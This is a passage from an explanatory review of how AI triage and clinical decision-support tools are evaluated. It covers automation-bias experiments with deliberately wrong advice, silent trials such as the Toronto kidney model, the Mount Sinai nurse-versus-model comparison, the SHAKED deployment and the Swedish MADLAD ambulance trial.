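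Because there is only one set of model answers, the researchers cannot train the classifier on some and test it on others, so they repeat the exercise with clinicians labelled as the "model". They count the real model as distinguishable if it is easier to pick out than more than 90% of the clinicians.

A model that passes ranks patients no more unusually than a typical clinician does, but its ranking may still be wrong. When clinicians disagree widely, even a poor ranking can fall within the range of theirs. A model may also fail because it correctly identifies a danger that all the clinicians missed.

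The researchers will also test for anchoring, in which seeing a tool's ranking pulls clinicians towards it. For each patient, they will compare the tool's ranking with the consensus of clinicians who saw the tool and the consensus of those who did not. The study can reliably detect only a shift of more than two places, which is large in a list of ten. It also cannot show whether a shift helps patients, because its standard is the clinicians' consensus, not patient outcomes.

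The team finished collecting data in January 2026 and expected to publish in mid-2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. Some of the same researchers have published *Evaluation of the FI-Lab, a laboratory-based, automated frailty index for acute care* (Ellis, Hanlon and colleagues, 2026), which studies patient cohorts rather than how clinicians rank patients.

### Deliberately wrong advice

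Automation bias appears in an experiment when clinicians do worse with wrong advice than with none. In one of the largest tests, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States to judge the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure. The clinicians first saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, which was an image showing what the model had responded to.

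The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Participants | No AI | Correct or standard advice | Wrong or biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students (Lyell and colleagues) | 60% | 81% | 49% |
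| Hospital clinicians, no explanation (Jabbour and colleagues) | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Hospital clinicians, with explanation (Jabbour and colleagues) | 73.0% | 77.4% | 63.9% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch) | – | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | – | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch) | – | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the results of Jabbour and colleagues, the standard model without explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3, about four times as much. If those effects stayed the same in practice, the AI would lower average accuracy once more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased. For the medical students, the equivalent figure is about two-thirds. The students gained much more from good advice, partly because it was always correct, whereas a standard model makes some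 mistakes.

More experienced radiologists did somewhat better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced ones rated fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the radiologists more trusting. A hospital could create the same effect by introducing a model during a quiet period in which it happens to make no visible mistakes.

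### Do explanations help?

Developers often add explanations so that clinicians can spot a model's mistakes. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to biased advice, and this improvement could easily have been chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images plainly showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw these images still did worse than without AI.

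Written explanations from language models have had better results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, each of which diagnosed the same 20 cases. The first group had no AI. GPT-4 gave the second a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and the fourth a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given little or no explanation.

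Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice only weakly support this. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong answer 30% of the time. Those who saw the plain diagnosis did so 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. The rate was much higher with the list of five, at 63% to 80%, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

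Part of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, a difference of one case in 20. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for this, so the reasoning may have made radiologists more willing to accept correct diagnoses. That would be useful, but it would not protect patients when the model is wrong.

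### When the AI withholds its advice

Another safeguard is selective prediction, in which the AI gives no advice on cases where it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians making treatment decisions in acute respiratory failure. Inaccurate advice made them treat more patients unnecessarily and miss more who needed treatment. Withholding that advice restored much of their overall accuracy, but they still missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI.

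The extra missed treatments occurred only among clinicians who had not used AI before. Perhaps they took the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. This would be dangerous in a waiting room, where a blank beside a patient's name could look like a low score. The display would need to show clearly that the patient has no estimate, and a test should count how often nurses then leave such patients too low in the queue.

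### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

Vignettes leave out the room, the equipment and the other staff. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) used a mock intensive care room at Imperial College London, with a mannequin that doctors could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart, a screen for the AI and a researcher playing the nurse.

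Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for the next hour. They then saw the AI's recommended doses and four kinds of explanation, and chose again. They also said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague, and whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

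The researchers had written all the recommendations. Each doctor received six, of which four were safe and two were unsafe because at least one dose was far too high or too low. The first was always safe, to establish some trust.

| | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recommendations | 76 | 152 |
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor asked for senior help after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

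The paper's abstract reports that doctors rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases in which the doctor only asked for senior help. A senior colleague would probably have stopped most of these recommendations, but the experiment did not include one. Doctors would have let 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead, about six of them without asking for help.

The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If a system made 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 were unsafe, doctors would stop 83 unsafe recommendations and about 2,870 safe ones at the rates in the experiment. They would probably become less willing to intervene after finding that nearly all their interventions were unnecessary. An experiment in which a third of the advice is unsafe cannot show how vigilant doctors would be after months of mostly good advice.

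Doctors who would stop a recommendation may still let it influence them. Festor and colleagues measured this as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)

If a doctor first chooses 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150, the recommendation's influence is 50/200, or 0.25. Average influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help, so access to a colleague may be an important safeguard.

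Colleagues can also persuade doctors to accept unsafe recommendations. The "nurse" followed a script and tried up to three times to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, went from stopping the unsafe doses to accepting them.

#### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. The doctors did not look significantly more at the explanations, although 19 doctors may have been too few to reveal a difference. Festor and colleagues add that the doctors did not go back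 to the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice.

The doctors nevertheless rated the explanations as useful, giving them 3.2 out of 4 on average. Their ratings of each type of explanation did not match how much they had looked at it. A hospital that judged explanations by a staff survey alone could keep a feature that clinicians like but rarely use.

### What carries over to triage

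The 83% should not be used to estimate how often nurses would reject an unsafe ranking. An extreme dose looks wrong to any intensive care doctor, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that choosing extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate. To notice that a patient has been wrongly placed eighth in a queue, a nurse has to compare that patient with seven others, and may never get that far down the list. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check.

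The doctors also worked without time pressure, spending about five minutes on each patient, and had to respond to every recommendation. A triage nurse faces interruptions and can accept a ranking by calling the next patient. For both reasons, nurses would probably miss more errors than the doctors did.

The method would suit triage well. Researchers could simulate a waiting room, include a few dangerous rankings among many sound ones, and record how often nurses correct the dangerous rankings and how often they wrongly change the sound ones. They could also have a senior nurse available, since asking for help was common in the experiment.

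Such a study should measure more than whether the nurse accepts the patient ranked first. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) arranges possible treatments in a grid and sorts clinicians' choices into those the AI mentioned, those next to them on the grid, and the rest. This can show whether advice changes decisions even when clinicians do not follow it exactly. In triage, a warning about one patient could similarly change how a nurse orders the others.

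Simulation can also compare different roles for the AI. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes a British project that tried six roles, from displaying information to making a recommendation to dealing directly with the patient and leaving the clinician to approve the result. Experienced clinicians held mock consultations with actors, using a fake AI tool in three randomly chosen roles. Both the clinicians and the actors expected the clinician to be held liable if something went wrong. That expectation may affect whether a nurse is willing to give a patient lower priority than the AI suggested, so researchers running triage experiments should tell participants who would be responsible.

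### Triage choices with no agreed right answer

All the experiments with planted errors require cases with a right answer, but some triage choices do not have one. For example, two soldiers may have equally serious injuries when a medic can treat only one, and experienced medics may disagree about whom to choose.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up a research programme called In the Moment to study such choices. The programme planned to measure how trusted medics make triage decisions and compare an algorithm's decisions with theirs. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that the idea came from medical imaging, where experts often outline the same organ slightly differently and researchers accept a computer's outline if it falls within the spread of the experts' outlines.

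The method has four main steps:

1. Medics make choices in a series of scenarios. Their answers show how much weight they give to certain attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four: whether a patient is to blame for the situation, whether the patient belongs to the medic's own unit, the medic's own safety, and whether to search for more casualties or stay with those already found.
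2. Developers adjust an AI to match a particular set of preferences. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by one of the companies involved, describes a system in which a language model scores each option on each attribute. A separate statistical model then picks the option that best fits the medic's preferences.
3. Researchers calculate an alignment score from the relationship between the medic's choices and the AI's. For example, a medic who consistently treats members of their own unit first would align well with an AI that does the same.
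4. The medic reviews the decisions of several decision-makers, rates how far they trust each one and chooses which they would rather delegate to.

McVay and colleagues report results from 64 American military medical staff, mostly combat medics. Participants trusted an AI more when its choices were closer to their own, but the correlation was only 0.22 for one attribute and 0.23 for several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation looked much stronger, because participants preferred the aligned AI to an unadjusted one in 85% of choices. But they had to pick one of the two, so they may have preferred the aligned AI without being willing to let it make a real decision.

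The researchers also tested whether medics' responses to the written scenarios predicted their behaviour in virtual reality, a more realistic setting. The medics' scores on the attributes predicted the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated.

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with the same methods at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the trials also covered how long a patient might live and with what quality of life. Medics made choices at a desk and then in virtual reality. Next, they reviewed decisions by a "medic" whose priorities either matched or conflicted with their own, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Withholding this prevents general opinions about AI from affecting the ratings, but the trials therefore measure trust in a supposed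 colleague. Medics who know they are dealing with software may respond differently. Dstl had not reported any findings when it described the trials in March 2026.

### Why trust does not measure correctness

When two patients have equal medical need, it may be reasonable to ask whether an AI's priorities match the medic's. Most triage decisions also depend on facts. Suppose one casualty has a conspicuous leg wound and another has less visible bleeding inside the abdomen. An AI with the same values as the medic could miss the internal bleeding and put the wrong patient first by the medic's own standards. If the medic also misses the bleeding, the AI's choice will seem sensible and may lead the medic to trust it more.

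An AI aligned with a medic can also reproduce the medic's faults. A medic who gives too much weight to whether a patient caused the incident will probably trust an AI that does the same. The scores are useful for checking whether an AI reflects a person's priorities, but someone else has to decide whether those priorities are acceptable.

Delegation is an even riskier measure of success when it becomes a target. Kitware says that DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions people delegate to AI from 60% in the medical phase to 85% in the next phase, which concerns cybersecurity. A persuasive system could reach 85% without making better decisions. Triage researchers would need to measure delegation separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, as with any other form of reliance.

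### Simulated clinicians

Recruiting clinicians is slow and expensive, so some researchers test their systems on software that imitates clinicians. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes a testbed that simulates psychologists using AI to assess depression and post-traumatic stress. The study used 276 recorded interviews and ran 480,000 simulated decisions across 48 combinations of screen design, time limit and type of psychologist. In each decision, the simulated psychologist could accept the AI's rating, raise it, lower it or defer.

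The main result was that adding a confirmation step before a simulated psychologist could override the AI raised acceptance by 23 percentage points. The increase follows from the program's rules. The simulated psychologist gives each action a probability and picks one at random. With the confirmation step, the program changes an override into an acceptance whenever the override's probability is below a set limit.

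Suppose the probabilities are 55% for accepting the rating, 30% for raising it and 15% for lowering it. With a limit of 20%, the program turns every decision to lower the rating into an acceptance, so acceptance rises from 55% to 70%. The confirmation step can only increase acceptance, and the researchers' choice of limit determines by how much. Running more simulations makes the estimated acceptance rate more precise but adds no evidence about real psychologists.

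Higher acceptance is also not necessarily safer. The testbed's predictions for post-traumatic stress were poorly calibrated because the interviews included few people with the condition. The model tended to underestimate the risk, so a design that discourages psychologists from overriding it could lead them to miss more patients. The reported decision times, almost all under 150 milliseconds, measure how fast the software runs, not how long a person would need.

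Cenacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated psychologists are simple and lack human traits such as fatigue. They recommend clearly labelling such results as simulations, running a small pilot with real clinicians and adjusting the program to match what those clinicians do. Researchers can then use a testbed to find broken buttons and missing records before a study starts, and to help choose which designs to test. For triage, the program would also need rules for how nurses compare patients in a queue, and experiments have so far produced little data on which to base those rules.

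## Silent trials and first supervised use

A silent trial runs a model on live patients while hiding its output from the staff who treat them. It tests how well the model performs when information arrives late, in pieces or not at all, as happens in a working department. Experiments with written cases don't test this, because the information is complete before the clinician starts. If the model does well in the silent trial, a few clinicians can begin to use it under supervision.

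### How a silent trial works

1. Connect the model to live data. The developers freeze the model and feed it from the hospital's record system instead of a research database.
2. Hide the output. The software stores its scores where clinicians cannot see them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial of this kind at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, which covered 1,052 admissions over six months.
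3. Log each prediction with its time and the data behind it. A triage trial also has to log who else was waiting at that moment.
4. Collect the clinicians' own judgement on the same patients before anyone knows the outcome.
5. Compare the model and the clinicians with the reference standard, and look closely at the patients on whom they disagreed.
6. Apply stopping rules set in advance.

Before the trial starts, a hospital might decide to halt it and repair the software if the data feed fails twice in a week. It might also decide to let nurses see the scores only if the model has identified at least 90% of critical patients over three months. Setting these rules in advance makes it harder for a team that has spent years on a model to explain away a bad result or end the trial after a lucky month.

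A silent trial should have a rule for what to do when a hidden score looks important. *Transforming sepsis management* raises this as an ethical problem, because a doctor might have been able to act on a prediction that the trial withheld. Suppose a researcher reads the log and sees a very high score for a man whom the nurses have left waiting. The trial is no longer silent if the researcher warns the nurses, but the man may come to harm if they aren't warned, although nobody yet knows whether the score is reliable. Researchers can avoid this dilemma by leaving individual scores unread until the patients have gone home and using an automatic check for missing data in the meantime.

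Ethics boards may also look beyond overall accuracy. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, they require checks for bias across patient groups at this stage, and researchers must document how the system handles deliberately difficult inputs before it moves to the next stage.

### Faults that past records hide

Suppose a nurse takes a patient's pulse at 14:05 but doesn't enter it until 14:40, correctly recording the time it was taken as 14:05. A test on past records would give the model the pulse from 14:05 onwards, but a live model would have had to rank the patient without it until 14:40.

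In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured how much such differences matter. Their model estimates each day which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital will develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a serious bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They ran it silently for almost a year, on 26,864 hospital stays. Afterwards they ran it again on the same stays, using data from the research database, which receives tidier data but between a day and a week late.

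| Data | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Research database, 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Research database, 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live feed, 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The second run lets the researchers split the fall in AUC into a part due to the passage of time and a part due to the data feed:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

When the data came from the same database, the model ranked the later year's patients slightly better than the earlier year's, so the whole drop in performance came from the live feed. The drop is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the researchers traced some of its causes. The feed failed on 10 of 356 days, and no patient got a score on those days. In 46 stays, the live and later scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of those patients had been in hospital during the failures.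 The live data on patients' past medicines also differed from the later version. When the researchers replaced only the medicine data with the later version, the AUC for the first half of the trial rose from 0.769 to 0.787.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for an infection and 0 for none, so lower is better. Changes over time worsened this score more than the data feed did. Ötles and colleagues call the calibration fair, which seems generous, because only 0.7% of patients became infected and a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.007. The hospital could use the model's predicted risks to rank patients, but not as probabilities.

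Some of the live data could be up to eight hours old. That delay is acceptable for a daily infection score, but a triage nurse would have decided long before the data arrived. A silent trial of triage therefore has to measure delays in minutes and count any score that arrives after the nurse's decision as missing.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger failure in Toronto. The model it tested reads ultrasound images of babies' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images set aside from the original data, but only 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial on 523 kidneys. The model had flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

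The team first suspected that the cause was a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the problem on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUC only to 0.51. The cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUC to 0.85. Because the team had found this fix using the trial's patients, it retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 more kidneys, where the AUC was 0.91.

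Changes in how staff write can do similar damage. In Poznań, the typical triage note shrank by half in one month in late 2025, and a silent trial running at the time would have detected the change. But a trial detects only the changes that happen while it runs, so a summer trial cannot show how well a model performs during winter flu. For that reason, the team that ran the Swedish dispatch trial kept checking its model for drift after dispatchers started using it.

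Many silent trials would miss faults like these. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, covers 75 such trials. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the model's output against the patient's true condition as established on site. No formal guidelines exist for these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), though an international group, Project CANAIRI, is developing some.

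A silent trial can show how often the clinicians and the model disagree, and which is right when they do. Even a flawless one cannot show how advice changes clinicians' behaviour, because they receive none. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial also cannot directly show a reduction in workload or reporting time.

### Nurses and a model at Mount Sinai

*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind. At six hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system, the researchers added a required yes-or-no question to the triage software about whether the patient would be admitted. Nurses answered it at the end of triage. Over two months, 574 nurses did so for 46,912 visits. The researchers compared their answers with predictions from a model they had built from about 1.8 million visits,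 which combines boosted decision trees for structured data with a language model for the triage notes.

| Prediction | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% | 85.7% | 52.2% |
| Model, counting a risk of 30% or more as "yes" | 85.4% | 70.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |
| Model, counting a risk of 50% or more as "yes" | 86.7% | 45.3% | 96.7% | 77.1% |
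| Nurses and model combined | 86.2% | – | – | – |
| "No" for every patient | 80.6% | 0% | 100% | – |

The last row is a calculation from the study's counts. Four in five patients went home, so someone who predicted "no admission" every time would have been almost as accurate as the nurses. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide. The model was most accurate at the 50% cut-off, where it missed more than half of the admissions.

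The comparison at the 30% cut-off is more informative because the nurses and the model predicted admission about equally often at that threshold, for 24% and 23% of patients. The model correctly predicted about 540 more admissions than the nurses and raised about 1,200 fewer false alarms, which is a clear advantage, at least for predicting admission.

But the model relied a good deal on information from the nurses. Its inputs included the triage level and note that the nurse had just recorded, and the triage level was among its three strongest single predictors, along with age and medical history. The study therefore compared a nurse's quick yes or no with a model that used the same nurse's observations as well as the patient's past records.

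This was not a complete silent trial either, because Nover and colleagues collected the nurses' answers as patients arrived but did not test the model as a fully integrated system running in real time. A fault like the one in Toronto could still appear when the hospitals connect the model. Nurses also left the question unanswered in 13% of visits. If they skipped it mostly when the department was busiest, the results may not hold for those hours, when a hospital most needs help.

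#### Why the combination added nothing

The researchers combined the two predictions by majority vote, so the combination predicted admission only if the nurse did and the model put the risk at 50% or more. It was right for 86.2% of patients, half a percentage point less than the model alone.

This was a hard test for the nurses to pass. If the nurse and the model had one vote each, "more than half" means both had to say yes. The nurse could then cancel the model's false alarms but could not add a patient it had missed. At that cut-off the model raised 1,230 false alarms and missed 4,986 admissions, so the rule let nurses correct only the less common kind of error.

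Limiting the swap test to patients with the same model score would be fairer to the nurses. It might still show that they add little, because the model already contains much of their judgement.

Any such formula combines two judgements that have already been made, whereas a nurse who sees the model's score may examine the patient again or abandon a correct worry. A nurse and model working together could therefore do better or worse than 86.2%. Nover and colleagues wonder whether the model alone might be enough, but their study cannot settle that because it did not show nurses the model's prediction and ask them to decide again.

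#### Admission is not urgency

Admission is the right outcome for planning beds, which was the study's purpose, but it is a poor substitute for urgency. Across all visits, the hospitals admitted 65% of patients at level 1 of the Emergency Severity Index, 39% at level 2 and 16% at level 3. But level 3 had so many patients that it accounted for about half of all admissions, more than levels 1 and 2 together. Most of these level 3 patients needed a bed but, in the triage nurse's judgement, could safely wait for a doctor.

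Conversely, 35% of the level 1 patients were never admitted. Some probably died in the department, and others recovered quickly after emergency treatment. Stays in the emergency department's own observation unit also did not count as admissions, so a patient who needed adrenaline within minutes for a severe allergic reaction and then spent the night there would be recorded as not admitted.

### DECIDE-AI and the first live use

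In the next stage, a few clinicians see the output while they treat real patients. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what researchers should report about such studies. The guideline, known as DECIDE-AI, draws on 151 experts from 18 countries and has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. Vasey and colleagues compare this stage to early drug trials, which test safety before a large trial measures benefit.

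Under the checklist reprinted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers should describe the intended users and how the tool fits into the patient's care. Readers of a triage study would need to know whether the users were volunteers who had helped design the tool or agency nurses on their first night, and how much training they had. They would also need to know when the score appeared, whether a nurse had to open another window to see it, and what the nurse was doing at the time.

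Researchers should explain how they looked for malfunctions and harmful advice, and report what they found. If they rely on staff to report problems, they will find fewer than if someone reviews every case. They should also report how often users went against the advice, and why.

The clinician-AI team can change during the study as nurses get used to the model and developers update it. Readers can't see either change if the report gives only one average for the whole period and omits the version numbers.

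The DECIDE-AI experts left out users' trust in the AI because there is no accepted way to measure it, according to *New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released*, and left out whether users can interpret the output because a tool may be valuable even if they can't. They also dropped two items on cost. Because DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline, a study can satisfy every item and still find that the tool is useless.

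The guideline applies only when the tool can affect care, so it doesn't cover silent trials. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* argues that this restriction helps stop readers from taking "prospective" as evidence of benefit when a model only ran alongside care. For example, the Mount Sinai paper describes its study as prospective, although no patient's care depended on the model.

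### SHAKED: good advice that doctors stopped opening

Few AI tools have reached live use in emergency departments. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, found 20 studies, seven of them on predicting risks such as deterioration or admission. A more recent example is SHAKED, developed at Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel. It uses several large language models and suggests diagnoses and treatments from a patient's history and test results. According to Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026), it also ranks patients waiting for scans and warns doctors about patients who looked well at triage but may soon deteriorate.

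*Nature Medicine* published a four-week evaluation of SHAKED in 2026. Yesil (2026) summarises the results in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* and shows that reports of emergency doctors abandoning an AI tool during their shifts refer to this study. A trial register entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025) very probably describes the study too. The entry does not name the tool, but it covers a language-model adviser in two emergency wings at Rambam, under the neurologist Shahar Shelly, who created SHAKED. It lists the project as observational, with the treating physician and a senior doctor making the final decision.

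The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with SHAKED and one without. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Yet patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.077).

One reason may be that doctors often did not open the tool. Use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A doctor with a 68% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would therefore have about a 60% chance after one hour, 36% after four and 13% after eight.

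Yesil attributes the decline in doctors' use of SHAKED to fatigue. Fatigue could explain lower use late in a shift, but not a decline over four weeks, unless the shifts also became longer or harder. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases it helped with. The odds of opening it were still about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that doctors were choosing when to use it as well as giving up on it.

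Neither a silent trial nor a half-hour experiment could have found this decline. It matters for triage because a tired clinician may most need a second opinion on a patient who arrives in the eighth hour of a shift. The decline would also be harder to detect with a list that reorders itself, because the software would record that the ranking was on the nurse's screen all night even if the nurse had stopped thinking about it by midnight. Researchers would have to track how often nurses depart from the ranking in each hour and whether they still catch its mistakes.

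The developers gave a more favourable account in July 2026, when they told the press that SHAKED had shortened the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. Technion UK reports these figures without explaining how the developers measured them. The hospital had by then used the system for six months, in both the adult and children's departments, so the system may have improved. But a comparison with a parallel unit is better evidence than the developers' figures, even though the two units' patients may have differed in ways that randomisation would have evened out.

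The study also does not answer the main question about prioritisation, because length of stay does not show whether the sickest patient was seen first. A wing's average length of stay could remain the same even if one patient with sepsis waited an hour too long.

The researchers found no adverse events, which is reassuring about common harms but is little evidence against uncommon ones. Suppose half of the patients were in the SHAKED unit and doctors opened the tool for half of those, or about 285 people. If its advice seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the researchers would have had only a one-in-four chance of seeing even one case.

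## Randomised and before-and-after studies in live care

Once staff can see a model's output, researchers can compare the decisions staff make with and without it. In a randomised trial, chance determines which patients or queues get the AI, so the two groups should otherwise differ only by luck. In a before-and-after study, a department switches the AI on for everyone, and researchers compare the months before with the months after. This is easier to arrange, but any changes in staffing, season or the mix of patients also affect the result.

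### MADLAD: who gets the next ambulance?

Spangler and colleagues ran the MADLAD trial from February 2021 to December 2024 in two Swedish regions, Uppsala and Västmanland, which have about 499,000 people and up to 32 ambulances. The trial covered adults to whom a nurse had given priority 2A or 2B. These lower-priority patients have to wait when ambulances run short.

1. An ambulance became available while two or more of these patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected them on the screen, leaving out any situation in which something other than illness would decide the matter, such as distance or a patient lying outdoors in the cold.
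2. The dispatcher pressed a button. The software calculated a risk score for each patient and assigned the whole situation at random to the AI group or the control group.
3. In the AI group, the software marked the patient with the highest score, in red if the model was confident and in orange if it was less so. In the control group, the scores stayed hidden.
4. In both groups, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls and then sent the ambulance to the patient they thought needed it most.

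The model uses boosted decision trees with 2,367 inputs. Of these, 1,432 are words and pairs of words from the nurses' notes and 861 are answers to the standard questions. The rest cover the type of call, the patient's age, sex and location, and the time. It predicts four outcomes:

- abnormal findings when the crew first checks the patient's airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness (weight 4)
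- transport to hospital with lights and sirens (weight 2)
- treatment by the crew, such as oxygen or a drug (weight 1)
- admission to hospital within 72 hours or death within 30 days (weight 1)

If the model gives a man risks of 20%, 10%, 60% and 50% for the four outcomes, his score is (4 × 20 + 2 × 10 + 60 + 50) / 8, or 26.3. A woman with risks of 30%, 15%, 40% and 30% scores 27.5, so the software marks her, although he is more likely to be admitted or die.

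A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS2 score, calculated from the first vital signs taken after the call. The ambulance crews who measured the vital signs did not know which group a patient was in. Many studies have shown that NEWS2 predicts patient outcomes, and the model had not been trained on it. However, the researchers had chosen the 4:2:1:1 weights to make the risk score behave like NEWS, so the standard may have favoured the model slightly.

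| | Control group | AI group | AI group, if dispatchers had always followed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations | 585 | 660 | 660 |
| Ambulance went to the patient with the highest risk score | 54.0% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS2 score | 62.5% | 68.3% | 72.2% (estimate) |

The odds of a correct decision were 1.28 times as high in the AI group (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63). The AI led to about one more correct decision in every 17 situations. A random choice would have been correct in 55.7% of situations, so dispatchers beat chance by 6.8 percentage points without the AI and 12.6 with it.

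These percentages count ties as correct. If every situation had involved exactly two patients, the 55.7% score for random choice would mean that about 11% were ties. Without those, the control group would have been right about 58% of the time and the AI group about 64%, which suggests that choosing between low-priority patients by telephone is hard even with a model.

Results were similar for the outcomes that the model was trained to predict. At the first site, the ambulance went to the patient with the worst combined outcome in 69.6% of situations with the AI and 63.0% without it. The average gap in NEWS2 between the patient who got the ambulance and those who waited was also wider with the AI (1.08 points versus 0.62), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

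Dispatchers also seemed to decide faster with the AI. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the AI and 202 seconds without it, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. The median wait across all patients was 45 minutes in both groups, as one would expect when the number of ambulances stays the same.

### When dispatchers overruled the model

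Without seeing the scores, dispatchers chose the model's top patient in 54.0% of situations, only slightly more often than by chance. With the marker, they did so in 80.9%. The marker therefore changed many decisions, which most tools in this field have not done.

Dispatchers overruled the model in about 126 situations. If they had followed it each time, the patient with the highest NEWS2 score would have gone first about 26 more times. By this standard, the team did better than dispatchers alone but worse than the model would have done alone, so it did not achieve complementarity.

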